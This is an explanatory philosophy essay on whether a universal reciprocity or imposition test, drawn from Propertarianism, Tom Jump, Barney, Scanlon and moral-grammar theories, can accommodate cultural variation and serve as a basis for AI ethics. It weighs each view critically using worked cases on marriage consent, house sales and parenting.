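# Moral universality and cultural variation: the reciprocity test of imposition as a basis for AI ethics

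## The question and its terms

Moral universalism is the view that at least some moral standards hold for everyone, whatever their society accepts. Societies follow different moral rules about marriage, property, punishment and much else, and philosophers have long disagreed about what this means for universalism. Some writers answer that the rules may vary while one test of wrongness holds everywhere, namely that an act is wrong if it imposes a burden on others that reciprocity does not allow. Štěpán gives a version of this answer in *Propertarianism*, written for the Natural Law Institute, a group on the internet right. He describes different populations arriving at different norms of property, and a "law of reciprocity" that distinguishes cooperation from imposition. If such a test works, an AI system could apply it without first choosing between cultures. Critics reply that applying it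 requires first settling what counts as an interest, a fair starting point, consent and a party (anyone whose interests the test counts), and that societies disagree about these things. The legal scholar Steven D. Smith (2004) made a similar criticism of a better-known principle, that the state may coerce people only to prevent harm to others. He argued in *The Hollowness of the Harm Principle* that this principle gives advocates an "illicit rhetorical advantage".

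### Relativism and universalism

The word "morality" can mean what is actually good or bad (the normative sense) or what people judge to be good or bad (the descriptive sense). Barrett (2026) notes in *Morality* that cognitive scientists have mostly studied morality in the descriptive sense. "Universal" is also ambiguous. It can describe a belief that everybody holds or a standard that binds everybody, and neither kind of universality implies the other.

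Descriptive relativism is the factual claim that societies differ in their basic moral judgements. Some definitions are stricter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004, last revised June 2026) requires that the disagreements be deep, widespread and much more significant than any agreements. The Encyclopedia of Evolutionary Psychological Science's *Cultural and Moral Relativism* requires that they be "irresolvable", an odd condition for a factual claim, since fieldwork alone could hardly establish it.

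Metaethical relativism holds that moral judgements are true or false only relative to a society or an agreement. "Polygamy is wrong" may therefore be true relative to one society and false relative to another, and it has no truth value beyond these. Unlike descriptive relativism, this view contradicts universalism. Wong (1998), in *Moral relativism*, defines a third kind, normative relativism, as the doctrine that it is wrong to judge or interfere with people who have adopted a different morality. Most philosophers deny that this doctrine follows from either of the other claims.

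Suppose one society requires only the couple's consent for a marriage, and another also requires the parents' consent. A descriptive relativist points to this difference and many others like it. A metaethical relativist adds that "a couple may marry against their parents' wishes" is true by the standards of one society and false by the standards of the other, and that neither society is mistaken. A universalist holds that some standard applies to both societies. That standard might condemn one of the customs or permit both, so universalism does not require everyone to follow the same customs.

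The modern debate owes much to anthropology. Franz Boas and his students, including Ruth Benedict and Margaret Mead, rejected earlier anthropologists' assumption of European superiority. In 1947, while the United Nations was debating universal human rights, the American Anthropological Association declared that moral values are relative to cultures and that nobody can show that one culture's values are better than another's. Social scientists in this tradition did not always distinguish the descriptive claim from the metaethical one.

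An apparent moral disagreement may not be a moral one. Two societies can both care about human welfare but promote it differently because their circumstances differ, or they can disagree about a matter of fact or religion, such as the nature of the soul. Wong (1998), in *Descriptive relativism*, gives the relativist's reply that this explains some disagreements but cannot explain many others, such as those over eating animals, the moral status of the foetus, or sacrificing one innocent person for a hundred.

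Even if the disagreement is real, one side may still be wrong. Moral objectivists think that moral judgements are ordinarily true or false absolutely, and that people can sometimes know which. They expect most disputes to result from factual or logical mistakes, prejudice or self-interest. Relativists answer that in some disputes neither side is at fault, because the two sides reason from frameworks with too little in common for any argument to persuade both. Even if relativists are right about that, metaethical relativism is only one possible conclusion. A sceptic would conclude that nobody has moral knowledge, and others that moral judgements cannot be true or false. Relativists must also explain which group a judgement is relative to, since a person can belong to a religion and a nation that take opposite views of abortion.

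Moral agreement across cultures proves no more than disagreement does. The literary scholar Hogan (2025), in *Ethical Universals*, accepts that something like the Golden Rule recurs across many traditions but denies that this gives the rule any moral force. He argues that fascist beliefs would not have become valid even if Nazi propaganda had persuaded everyone. He admits that the point is partly trivial for him, because he thinks there are no objective facts about norms. But one can reach the same conclusion without sharing that view. Even if every society happened to adopt the same code, moral judgements might still be true only relative to that code, so a metaethical relativist could accept the unanimity without giving up relativism.

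The evidence from surveys and ethnographies still matters because it makes some positions easier to hold and others harder, though it does not decide between them. The usual arguments for metaethical relativism start from disagreement, so they would lose their main premise if the disagreement turned out to be shallow. Hogan thinks that a widely shared norm at least cannot be criticized as belonging to one culture only.

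### Rules and tests

A rule such as "Never lie" forbids a kind of act, and to know whether it condemns a given act, one need only know whether the act was a lie. A universal rule forbids the same kind of act everywhere. A universal test is a procedure for judging a case by its facts, and the case can be a moral rule as well as an act.

The Golden Rule works more like a test than a rule, because it mentions no particular kind of act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as implying a "role-reversal test", in which people ask how they would wish to be treated if they were on the receiving end. People can apply this test to the rule "never lie". Someone hiding from a murderer would not want a friend to follow that rule if the murderer came to the door and asked where they were, so "never lie" does badly on the test if it allows no exceptions.

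The difference is easier to see when written out. A universal rule has the form "for every act *a*, if *a* is a lie, then *a* is wrong". A universal test has the form

*V* = *T*(*a*, *c*, *p*)

where *V* is the verdict, *a* is the act or rule in question, *c* is the circumstances, and *p* is the parameters, meaning inputs that may be set differently in different societies. The test is universal if *T* is the same for everyone. It does not follow that *V* is the same for everyone, because a change in *c* or *p* can change it. Barrett raises the possibility that differing customs about what to wear to a funeral rest on one principle, "don't be rude". Black may be respectful at one funeral and white at another, and the principle is constant because local custom is one of the things it takes as given.

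Circumstances and parameters enter the formula in the same way, but anyone can check a circumstance, such as whether a well has run dry, while somebody has to choose a parameter. One example is what Hogan calls the "scope parameter", which is whether a person's ethics gives priority to relatives, friends and fellow members of a group or counts strangers equally. Two people can agree on every fact of a case and still reach opposite verdicts because they set this parameter differently. Much of the argument over the reciprocity test is about how many of its inputs are circumstances and how many are parameters.

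### Harm, imposition and reciprocity

In ordinary speech, to harm people is to leave them worse off. That definition is incomplete without a baseline, the situation against which the outcome is compared. In *Harm Principles*, Edwards uses a case of two malicious doctors to show how much the choice of baseline matters. Doctor A gives a feverish patient a drug that prolongs her fever. If he had not, Doctor B would have poisoned her.

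- On a temporal baseline, the comparison is with the moment before the act. The patient already had a fever, so Doctor A has not harmed her.
- On a counterfactual baseline, the comparison is with what would otherwise have happened. She would have been poisoned, which is no better than a fever, so again he has not harmed her.
- On a normative baseline, the comparison is with the position she is morally entitled to be in. She is entitled to be free of both doctors' interference, so he has harmed her.

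The normative baseline gives the answer most people want here, at the price of needing a prior view about entitlements.

A definition of harm must also specify in what respect a person has to be worse off. On a wide view, being worse off in any respect counts as harm. On a narrower view, only what reduces someone's prospects in life counts, so a painful visit to the dentist usually does no harm. Holtug (2002), in *The harm principle*, sees a problem with using the wide view to limit the state's power, because the harm principle will do too little to protect individual liberty if any negative effect on a person may count as harm.

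An imposition is a cost or constraint placed on someone without their consent. Accounts differ on what else the definition needs. Lester, in *Libertarian Philosophy Versus Propertarian Dogma*, counts even low-level radiation inflicted on people without their consent as an imposition, though a trivial one, because he considers it objectively invasive. Štěpán instead defines an imposition as what people perceive as one, and what leads them to demand restitution or punishment. He then adds criteria of consent, disclosure and compensation.

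Harm and imposition often go together, but either can occur without the other. Suppose two people sit a competitive examination for a single post. The one who fails is worse off than she would have been without her rival, so on a counterfactual baseline the rival has harmed her. But the rival has not imposed on her, because she entered knowing the terms and the rival won within them. (On a normative baseline she has not even been harmed, since she was never entitled to the post.) John Stuart Mill used this example in *On Liberty* (1859) to show that society does not owe people protection from every loss that others cause them. He argued from the general interest rather than from consent. He thought it served that interest better for people to pursue their aims undeterred by the disappointment of competitors, and he wanted society to interfere only against fraud, treachery or force. He treated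 success in an overcrowded profession the same way, though the appeal to consent is weaker there because those who are crowded out may never have agreed to a contest.

Edwards takes an example of an imposition that does no obvious harm from the legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein. A man enters a stranger's home without permission, naps in the bed and leaves. Nobody ever learns of it, and it has no discernible effects. Ripstein holds that the man wronged the owner and that no plausible conception of harm covers what he did. The philosopher Joel Feinberg would disagree about the harm, because on his account a trespass can damage an owner's interest without the owner noticing. Anyone who calls the nap an imposition has to identify what the owner lost, and the natural answer is her say over who comes into her home. If only losses she could detect counted, the man would have done nothing wrong.

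As a test of imposition, reciprocity requires that dealings be acceptable to every party as an exchange. Others use the word differently. Peter Singer calls the Golden Rule a form of reciprocity. Hogan, in reply, says the word suggests to him tit for tat, doing to others as they have done to you, whether good or ill. He regards the Golden Rule as directly opposed to that, because it asks people to treat others well however they have behaved.

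If a man lends his neighbour a ladder because she lent him a drill last month, he is returning good for good. If he breaks her ladder because she broke his, he is returning harm for harm. If they agree that he may use her ladder on Saturdays in return for mowing her lawn, both accept the terms. From these descriptions alone, only the last case meets the exchange condition. Evidence that people in a society prize the return of favours, or practise revenge, is therefore not enough to show that they think every dealing must be acceptable to everyone it affects.

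### What grounding machine ethics would require

Machine ethics is the attempt to give AI systems a way to tell acceptable conduct from unacceptable conduct. To serve as its basis, a test would have to meet three requirements.

*Verdicts in new cases.* People will ask an AI system for things that no designer foresaw. A couple might want help keeping their wedding secret from their parents, in a country where parents expect to be asked. A list of approved and forbidden acts doesn't cover such a request, and a test doesn't help if its users cannot work out what it implies.

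The same facts should lead to the same verdict, regardless of how the request is phrased or which engineer set up the system. Verdicts may still differ between societies, provided that the relevant difference is itself among the facts. The test would have to settle whether parents' expectations are such a fact or only an opinion that the couple may ignore.

A *justification that people of different traditions could accept* is one that they could accept without giving up their traditions, even if not everyone accepts it already. Agreement on the verdict is not enough, because people can reach the same verdict for incompatible reasons and then disagree about the next case.

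A standard can meet some of these requirements and fail others. A system that refused every request would give the same verdict every time, but few people in any tradition would think its refusals justified. The Golden Rule has adherents in many traditions, but on a simple reading its answer about a given remark depends on whether the person applying it enjoys or dreads blunt criticism.

Requiring shared justification is also different from claiming that moral universalism is true. A standard might be true yet unacceptable to most traditions, and some metaethical relativists could welcome a common test. The philosopher Gilbert Harman, for example, argues that judgements about what a person ought to do hold only among people who have made an implicit agreement. Someone who accepts this view could treat the test as a proposal for a wider agreement.

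Writers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on acceptable goals and values, disagree about how much alignment should require. The forum essay *Alignment to What?* argues that acceptability is not enough. On its account, if a system is grounded in people's preferences, no one can appeal to a standard above those people, so whoever controls the system can turn it to a hostile purpose. *Morality as Cooperation Part II* tries to derive such a standard from the benefits of cooperation, in steps that any rational agent should be able to follow. *A pluralist perspective on AI Alignment* cautions against hoping for universal moral discovery or agreement, and suggests that the people who train AI systems instead work towards a more coherent version of their own morality.

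## How the reciprocity account decides what is an imposition

Štěpán starts with what people do and then turns to what they ought to do. He sets out the ideas of Curt Doolittle, an American entrepreneur. Digital Podcast introduces Doolittle as an independent theorist in the conservative libertarian tradition and the founder of the Propertarian Institute, an earlier name for the Natural Law Institute. Štěpán, however, rejects the libertarian label and develops much of the account by contrasting it with libertarianism.

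The account is part of a political programme, and Štěpán published it in the Institute's own newsletter, without peer review. He ends with complaints about global monopolies, "mass movements of capital and migrants" and the privatization of commons, and says that the Institute wants reforms to stop them. *Propertarian Movement*, a glossary entry from the Anti-Defamation League, which monitors antisemitism and extremism, describes the group promoting Doolittle's philosophy as racist, antisemitic, anti-immigrant and misogynistic. None of this shows that the reasoning about reciprocity is mistaken, but it does give readers a reason to check whether the political conclusions follow from that reasoning or come from somewhere else.

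### From acquisition to property

Štěpán's first premise is that people, like all conscious animals, act to acquire. They want the greatest return in the shortest time, with the least effort, the most certainty and the lowest risk. He calls whatever they seek their interests, and accepts that individuals and groups differ radically in what they think is worth having. Keeping what one has and giving something up now for a later gain both count as acquisition. He holds that emotions exist to measure changes in a person's interests.

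The premise rules out very little, because anything a person seeks counts as an interest. Someone who gives a kidney to a stranger must therefore be acquiring something, perhaps the stranger's recovery. So the premise doesn't imply that people are selfish, and the later steps depend more on what Štěpán says about incentives.

He thinks that ethics has to begin with the question "Why shouldn't I kill you and take your stuff?" Telling a would-be robber that robbery is illegitimate changes nothing, in his view, except with the rare person whom the argument convinces. The only answer that works is that the robber will do better by leaving his victim alone. To refrain is to pass up the loot, and Štěpán treats this cost as an investment, which people will make only if they expect a return. Those who break the norm must also face punishment or removal by men who think it worth keeping. (He does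 mean men. He asserts that women are typically not inclined to enforce property norms of their own accord, and gives no evidence.)

Štěpán does not put this in symbols, but the condition for one person to respect a norm is roughly

*r* > *g* − *pf*

where *r* is what the person expects to gain by respecting the norm, *g* is the gain from breaking it, *p* is the chance of punishment and *f* is what the punishment would cost. An equilibrium exists when enough people benefit from the norms to go on enforcing them. Nobody has to sign or even imagine a social contract.

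One person cannot uphold such a system alone, so Štěpán regards the system, and the territory where it operates, as the shared property of those who maintain it. Private ownership depends on this commons, and he says libertarians have the order backwards when they start from the individual owner. A group may therefore attach conditions to ownership, such as letting a farmer control a field only while he uses it.

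Štěpán considers property to be anything that is defended, whereas libertarians limit it to what other people can verify. His list of interests includes the body, physical possessions, time, attention, skills, relationships, reputation, privacy and opportunities, and a group can also defend its culture or its norms. Populations with different traits and circumstances need different things and so develop different norms. Herders might defend a right of passage over land that farmers would fence off, and each group's rule would suit its way of life. But Štěpán says that some norms have much better results than others for a people's flourishing.

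### Six criteria and one sale

Reciprocity enters as the line between cooperation and imposition, and Štěpán reduces it to three criteria. Suppose that Anna sells her house to Ben.

- *Voluntary.* All interested parties must consent, and nobody may get that consent by threatening a person's body, belongings, relationships or reputation. If Anna made Ben sign by threatening to reveal an affair, the sale fails. Štěpán notes that some libertarians defend blackmail, which he puts down to their not recognizing reputation as property.
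- *Exhaustively informed.* Each party must tell the others everything they need to know, especially about costs and risks. Anna has heard that a motorway will pass the garden, and she expects the price to fall. Štěpán asks whether it is not fraud to sell without mentioning such an expectation, and he evidently thinks it is.
- *Warrantied.* The seller must make good any loss that results from her error or irresponsibility, through restitution, repair or replacement. If Anna patched the roof badly and it leaks in the first winter, she pays.

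He then adds three criteria that he calls redundant because they follow from the others. An exchange must be *productive*, meaning that it leaves everyone taking part better off in their own judgement. Anna's sale is productive if she would rather have the money and Ben would rather have the house. An exchange must also have *no negative externality*, meaning that it imposes nothing on other people covered by the same legal system. The sale would fail this test if Ben turned the house into a nightclub and kept the neighbours awake. Finally, it must be *free of hazards*, meaning that nobody baits another person into something they would regret if they fully understood the consequences. Anna would create a hazard if she tempted Ben with a loan that is cheap for a year but then becomes ruinous.

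The three additions are less redundant than Štěpán suggests. He says no one would enter an unproductive exchange willingly and with full information, but he also says people sacrifice long-term gains for present ones far more often than the reverse. Ben could know everything about the loan, want the house badly enough to sign, and still be worse off for the next thirty years. The derivation works only if "perceived interests" means Ben's interests as he sees them on the day he signs.

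The hazard criterion raises a similar difficulty. Štěpán's examples are drugs, pornography and video games. A smoker who has read every warning and still buys cigarettes is willing and informed, and if the cigarettes are as described, nobody owes her a repair. If the hazard criterion permits the sale, a warning label is enough to satisfy it, which seems weaker than Štěpán wants. If it forbids the sale, it adds a restriction that is not in the first three criteria.

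In the nightclub case, Štěpán treats an externality as an involuntary and uninformed exchange with an outsider. (Assault is likewise an exchange to which the victim never agreed.) The first criterion then supports the neighbours' complaint, but only if they count as interested parties. If every neighbour counts, any of them can block the sale. Štěpán doesn't say how to draw the line. He leaves the same question open for marriage, where he asks whether the couple's consent is enough or whether other relatives have an interest in the future of their families.

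Doolittle describes a use for such criteria in software in *Doolittle's Position on Ending “Terrible” LLM Code using Runcible*, a post written in the third person. He complains that large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, take statistical shortcuts and lose track of a carefully planned design. His product, Runcible AI, wraps around an existing model and checks each consequential output for truth, reciprocity, practical possibility and liability. The system rejects an output that breaks the constraints or releases it with its limits stated, and records the decision. The post attributes the reciprocity tests to the Institute's framework and lists government, defence, healthcare, finance and law as the intended fields. It does not explain how the software would identify the interested parties to a decision or establish that they had consented, and it reports no trials. Doolittle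 does not claim in the post that the tests would suit every culture.

### From describing norms to recommending a law

After defining property as whatever is defended, Štěpán remarks that everything so far has been descriptive. He has said what groups typically defend, not what they must defend. Soon afterwards he introduces "our recommended system of rule of law". By default, this system would protect every interest that people have demonstrated by defending, improving or maintaining something, unless it violates another's property. Applying that condition requires already knowing what the other person's property is. The system would also make specific exceptions, such as a ban on private nuclear weapons, and require exchanges between citizens to be reciprocal.

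A hypothetical market town whose custom is "buyer beware" illustrates this step. Sellers may not lie, but they need not volunteer anything, and a buyer who demands his money back for a fault he could have spotted is mocked. The townspeople have enforced the custom for generations, and enough of them do well under it to keep it going. The custom is the kind of equilibrium Štěpán describes, but by his second criterion, much of the town's trade consists of impositions.

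This also exposes a conflict between Štěpán's two accounts of imposition. The first goes by what people perceive and want redress for. The townspeople want no redress when a seller keeps quiet, so by that account the seller has not imposed on anyone. By the second account, which applies his criteria, the seller has. To prefer the criteria, Štěpán needs a reason beyond how the townspeople see their own dealings.

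Štěpán's reason is about incentives. He says that, beyond what they need to survive, people invest only in things they can count on being defended and expect a return from, and he recommends his system "to that end". A society that wants people to invest does well to protect what they invest in, but the buyer-beware town does this too, since everyone knows the custom and can hire a surveyor. Štěpán also cannot be aiming for every kind of investment, since he denies that luxury is a desirable primary goal for a society and wants to discourage addictive pastimes, though people put a great deal of time and money into both. He would have to say which investments a society should want, which is a question of value.

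Štěpán might appeal instead to flourishing. If he could define flourishing and show that societies flourish more when sellers must disclose and compensate, he would have a good case for the criteria. He asserts that some norms have better results but does not make that case. He might also appeal to stability, since he criticizes libertarianism for failing to produce a stable system. Perhaps towns that tolerate sharp practice tend to break down as grievances accumulate. This empirical claim may well be true of some towns, but others could keep such a custom going indefinitely by enforcing it.

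Calling the result natural law does not help either. *Three Concepts of Natural Law* (Vacura, 2022) traces three ideas under that name back to ancient Greek philosophy. One is the law of the strongest, which people can observe among animals. Štěpán's picture of property, as claims that last only while somebody is ready to fight for them, has something in common with this idea, but the duty to tell Ben about the motorway does not, and people cannot observe that duty among animals.

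One of the political conclusions reflects a view about what people owe their nation and does not follow from the criteria alone. Štěpán exempts "necessary responsibilities and duties" towards family, community and nation from the demand for reciprocity, and says that these are voluntary only in the sense that anyone who dislikes them may leave the country. For most people, leaving means losing many of their relationships, yet he counts a threat to relationships as coercion when one person makes it to another.

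The recommended law could still be a good one. There are many good reasons to require sellers to disclose known faults, and people could adopt this rule without accepting anything else in the programme. But someone could prefer the buyer-beware custom without being wrong about any fact that Štěpán describes.

### Jump's simpler rule

Tom Jump, who has defended his view in a book and on YouTube, proposes in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that every involuntary imposition on the will of a conscious being is immoral, and that all voluntary assistance of such a will is moral. These are his only foundational rules. He counts an action or a state of affairs as an imposition if it "overrides, constrains, or frustrates" a conscious agent's will and the agent has not agreed to it. He asks only whether someone was forced against their will, and does not mention exchange, disclosure or compensation.

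Because states count as well as actions, a rock that falls on a hiker imposes on her. Jump accepts this and distinguishes badness, which depends on whether something has violated a will, from blame, which depends on whether an agent is responsible for the violation. The rock's fall is bad, but nobody is to blame. Štěpán's account does not cover this case, since a rock cannot be a party to an exchange. Jump's distinction is useful for accidents. If the brakes of a well-kept car suddenly fail and it hits a pedestrian, one may want to say that something morally bad happened to the pedestrian without blaming the driver.

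Jump also denies that good results justify coercion. He considers it immoral to kill one unwilling person to save five, even though doing so reduces total suffering. It may be less bad than the alternative, but that does not make it good. In *How ChatGPT Rates This Moral Model Compared to Major Religions (Seeking Critique)*, Jump adds that the theory "does not issue commands" and that nobody is required to impose on others to bring about a better world. The forum LessWrong automatically rejected this version under its rule against machine-assisted writing. Jump reports that ChatGPT rates his theory unusually high for consistency and clarity. He concedes that this does not make it correct, and a chatbot's rating is no evidence that it is.

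The main problem with the rule is the word "frustrates". Suppose a man proposes marriage and the woman refuses. She has frustrated his will without his consent, so by the definition she has imposed on him. Forcing her to accept would be a much worse imposition. Any sensible account should count only the forced acceptance as an imposition, but Jump's definition also counts the refusal. An exchange condition handles the case more easily, because marriage is an exchange that needs both people's agreement, and the woman's refusal takes nothing from the man that was his.

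Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum raised other problems. One said that the core claim, taken literally, makes genocide no worse than stealing a phone, since both are involuntary impositions and the rule has no way to rank them. Jump denied that he regards all immoral acts as equivalent and said that he answers such questions in a fuller statement on his website. Another commenter pointed out that if reducing harm matters when comparing unavoidable tragedies, as Jump allows, then the theory has a second principle after all. The same commenter raised the two most serious objections, that the rule seems to make parenting impossible and that it makes stopping a murderer wrong.

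### Restraining murderers and raising children

A murderer wants to kill, and a bystander who pins him to the ground frustrates that want without his consent. The distinction between badness and blame does not excuse her, because she is plainly responsible for pinning him down. She could argue that this was less bad than letting him kill. But according to Jump, coercion does not become moral by preventing something worse, so she has still acted immorally, though for a good cause.

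Applying a reciprocity condition to the murderer's plan first can avoid this result. The victim has not agreed to die, so the killing would be an imposition. Štěpán's system protects an interest only if it violates nobody else's property, and his list of interests includes the body, so the murderer's interest in killing gets no protection. A bystander who stops the murderer takes nothing the murderer was entitled to keep. Unlike Jump's rule, which treats all wills alike, the reciprocity test discounts a will to impose on others.

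This answer seems right but incomplete. It depends on knowing who imposed first, which is obvious when one man is holding the knife but much less so when two families claim the same well and each regards the other's fence as the attack. It also leaves open how much force the bystander may use, and whether she may continue once the danger has passed. Štěpán suggests roughly how the seriousness of an imposition might vary when he calls time "an ultimate currency" into which every cost translates. But he doesn't explain how to convert different costs into time, and it is hard to see how one would do this for the loss of a life.

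Children are a harder case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Libertarianism* says that libertarians allow force to stop people from violating others' rights but not to make them serve their own good. This rule justifies stopping a murderer, but not a father grabbing his three-year-old as she runs towards a busy road, because she is violating nobody's rights and he is acting for her good.

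Štěpán's exemption for family duties takes parenting out of the test, so it doesn't help distinguish good parenting from bad. His hazard criterion is more useful because it is based on what people would regret if they were fully aware of the consequences. A child who understood traffic would be glad that somebody had held her back from the road. A defender of the reciprocity test could generalize this by requiring that people who cannot yet consent be treated only in ways they would accept if they understood. This condition would allow a father to hold his daughter back from the road, but not to hire her out and spend her wages on himself.

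But this answer replaces actual consent with hypothetical consent, and that replacement needs a limit. The informed smoker may also later wish that somebody had stopped her. If hypothetical consent is enough in her case, officials would be allowed to treat adults as parents treat children. If it is not enough, the test needs an account of who is competent to decide for themselves. Such an account is surely possible, and Jump's rule would need one too, because his one principle does not by itself permit the father's act.

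### Positive and negative reciprocity

The cases so far concern what people may not do to each other, but reciprocity can also refer to what they should do for each other. In *Social Gravity* (*Journal of Libertarian Studies*, 2026), Barney distinguishes negative from positive reciprocity. Negative reciprocity means refraining from aggression and punishing those who commit it. Positive reciprocity means offering benefits to others, often before they have done anything in return, and repaying the benefits one receives. He regards both as moral obligations but argues that people may use defensive force to enforce only the negative kind. Those who neglect the positive kind may face nothing harsher than ostracism, boycotts, public criticism and a bad reputation.

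Barney explains the difference partly in terms of information. A homesteader who shares a meal with a neighbour finds out whether the neighbour returns favours, and he loses much less by learning this over a meal than in a famine. If the law compelled the neighbour to repay, his repayment would show only that he obeys the law. Barney also thinks that generous acts are valuable because they are voluntary, so forcing them destroys their value.

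The distinction helps to classify the bystander in the murder case, since Barney's negative reciprocity includes defence against aggression. It also distinguishes her from a bystander who watches a stranger drown and doesn't bother to throw a rope. The second bystander has attacked nobody, so on Barney's view his neighbours may shun him but may not use force against him. Jump would count the drowning as bad and a rescue as moral, though he says his theory contains no commands.

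One weakness is that Barney's negative reciprocity combines refraining from harm, which a person can do even toward a complete stranger, with punishment, which responds to something another person has done. The evidence he cites is mostly about punishment. He reports that in an experiment by the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter, 84 per cent of subjects paid to punish free riders in anonymous games from which they could expect no future benefit. This suggests that people resent being exploited, but it does not show when they may use force. For positive reciprocity, he cites the sociologist Alvin Gouldner as having identified a universal norm of returning benefits, but in the sentence Barney quotes, Gouldner says only that he suspects the norm is as universal as the incest taboo.

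Barney and Štěpán also disagree about what the law should enforce. Anna's duty to tell Ben about the motorway is a duty to do something for him, and Štěpán would give it legal force. Under Barney's division, the law could act only if her silence amounted to fraud or a breach of contract. Otherwise Ben could only warn other buyers about her. They disagree more about duties to the community. Barney says the state itself violates negative reciprocity, so on his principles a compulsory tax for a flood wall would be aggression against anyone who refused to pay. Štěpán would presumably count this tax among the duties people can escape only by leaving the country.

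## How one test can produce different moral rules

Defenders of a universal test have a good answer to anyone who points to the variety of human customs, since one test can give different verdicts when its parameters differ. The parameters of a reciprocity test fall into three groups, so it has the form

*verdict* = *T*(*act*; *parties*, *interests*, *entitlements*)

The entitlements specify which of their interests the parties may demand that others respect. Leaving aside disclosure and compensation, an act is wrong under *T* if it sets back one of these protected interests without the consent of the party whose interest it is. If each group sets the last three inputs for itself, two societies can apply *T* correctly and still have different moral rules.

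### Who must agree to a marriage

The question that Štěpán left open, whether relatives must also consent to a marriage, shows how this works. Suppose that in a certain town the only parties to a marriage are the bride and groom, while in a nearby valley their parents are parties too. The same test then gives these verdicts:

| Act | Town | Valley |
|---|---|---|
| A couple marries against the parents' wishes | Permitted | Imposition on the parents |
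| The parents block a wedding by refusing consent | Imposition on the couple | Permitted |
| The parents marry off a daughter who refuses | Imposition on the daughter | Imposition on the daughter |

In the valley, parents who refuse are declining an exchange that needs their agreement, as a woman does when she turns down a proposal. The verdicts in the last row match because both societies count the daughter as a party and give her the right to refuse.

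The other two inputs also affect which rule the test produces. The valley could count parents as parties but entitle them only to a hearing, in which case the couple could marry after listening to them. Štěpán includes opportunities among the interests that people defend, so a man whose beloved marries someone else has lost an interest. Both the town and the valley therefore have to deny that he was entitled to it, or he could forbid the wedding.

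Whether this example supports universalism depends on why the lists differ. Perhaps parents in the valley hand over their land at the wedding and live with the couple in old age, while parents in the town have pensions. Both societies might then be following the same principle, "get the consent of anyone whose livelihood depends on the match". We can test this by imagining that the valley's parents also get pensions and keep their land. If people there would then stop asking for parental consent, the lists differed only because of circumstances. If they would still require parents to consent because they are parents, the list of parties is a parameter.

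Gilbert Harman draws the line between relativism and universalism in nearly the same place. In *What Is Moral Relativism?*, he defines normative moral relativism as roughly the view that different people can be subject to different ultimate moral demands. (Wong uses "normative relativism" for a different doctrine.) According to a lecture handout in MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* (2009), different demands on two people amount to relativism only if no further demand applies to both of them and explains the difference by their situations.

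The principle about livelihoods would be another demand of this kind. "Follow your own society's list" also seems to qualify, since it applies to everyone and explains every difference. If that were enough, almost any relativist would count as a universalist. The shared demand therefore needs some content of its own, and universalists have looked for it in several places.

### Scanlon's principles that nobody could reasonably reject

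T. M. Scanlon's contractualism bases right and wrong on what people can justify to one another. In *What we owe to each other*, Scanlon (1998) uses "parametric universalism" for the view that fixed moral principles require different things under different conditions. He thinks contractualism allows for most of the variation that relativists have claimed.

On Scanlon's account, an act is right if it is allowed by principles that no one could reasonably reject. Suikkanen explains in *Contractualism* how to find these principles. We compare a principle that permits a kind of act with one that forbids it, and ask what each person's life would be like if everyone adopted each principle. People's reasons for objecting to a principle are the burdens it would place on them. The principle no one could reasonably reject is the one whose strongest individual objection is weaker than the strongest individual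 objection to any alternative.

In the town, parents could object to free choice of spouse only because they would lose their say. A young couple could object much more strongly to a parental veto, so Scanlon's procedure supports free choice. In the valley, the parents' objection is much stronger, because they might lose their home if their son married a woman who would not let them live there. But the procedure still might not support a veto, because it compares every principle that could govern the case. A third principle, that children must provide for their parents whomever they marry, would protect the parents and burden the couple less. We can therefore use the procedure to explain a custom by its conditions and still conclude that the custom should change.

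Scanlon also limits which objections count. Parents cannot object that a marriage without their consent would wrong them, because that is the question being decided. Nor can they add other villagers' disappointment to their own. These limits make it harder to choose inputs to suit a verdict, but it remains possible because Scanlon has to hold some principles fixed while he assesses others. For example, if the valley's property rules already make the parents' gift of land conditional on their approval, the valley's parents start with an entitlement that the town's parents lack.

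Scanlon asks what people *could* reasonably reject, not what they actually accept. Suikkanen's explanation is that some people care so little about their own interests that they don't object to bad treatment. A daughter in the valley who has learned from childhood that her wishes don't matter might accept any husband her father picks. Štěpán's criterion of voluntariness seems to require nothing more, as long as nobody threatened her. Scanlon would say that she could reasonably reject a principle that lets fathers choose their daughters' husbands, even though she does not.

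Adams (2001) points out that there could be several sets of principles that no one could reasonably reject, though some types of act would be wrong under all of them. Scanlon says that if several principles would be acceptable and a community has adopted one, it is wrong to break it merely for one's own convenience. Privacy customs are an example, since people need some rule about when to enter a neighbour's house but can live with various rules. Adams leaves open whether all the sets would forbid enough of the same acts. The universal part of morality would be small if they agreed only on murder and torture.

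### Moral grammar

Other writers look for the constant part of morality in human psychology. Linguists such as Noam Chomsky explain why almost everyone has a language, but not the same one, by proposing an inborn capacity that develops differently in different surroundings. The legal scholar John Mikhail proposes a similar "universal moral grammar". *The Mentalist Theory of Ethics and Law* (Mahlmann, 2023) lists some of Mikhail's principles, which people are thought to know without being able to state them. They include bans on intentional battery and homicide, a duty to rescue, and the principle of double effect, which sometimes permits a harm that the agent foresees but does not intend.

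Mahlmann prefers principles of justice, altruism and respect. His account of justice is close to the formula for *T*. He holds that what each person receives should be proportional to how far they meet a relevant criterion, which one can write as

*g* = *k* × *c*

where *g* is the person's share of the good, *c* is how far the person meets the criterion, and *k* is the same for everyone. At a children's party the criterion is being a guest, every child meets it equally, and so every child gets the same party favours. Mahlmann says that political struggles have mostly concerned the criterion and who meets it, and not whether equals deserve equal treatment. Opponents of women's rights, for instance, could accept the principle and deny that women were fully human.

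This is good evidence that a principle can hold despite deep disagreement, but it also shows that the principle rules out little on its own. If the criterion is noble birth, commoners score zero and receive no rights, and the equation still holds. Mahlmann avoids this result by arguing that humanity is the only reasonable criterion for basic rights. Most readers today will agree with him, but the conclusion comes from the criterion, not from proportionality.

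Jackendoff (2009), in *The Natural Logic of Morals and Laws*, also starts from linguistics but expects less to be universal, concluding that all cultures share a sense of morality but differ in their particular morals. An honour-based culture may require people to retaliate for a harm, while other cultures may allow it or tell them not to. A single moral code can have different rules on retaliation for different kinds of case. Groups also differ in whether they expect generosity to strangers or let them fend for themselves. Jackendoff sees limits to this variation, and would not expect to find a society that treated outsiders better than its own members.

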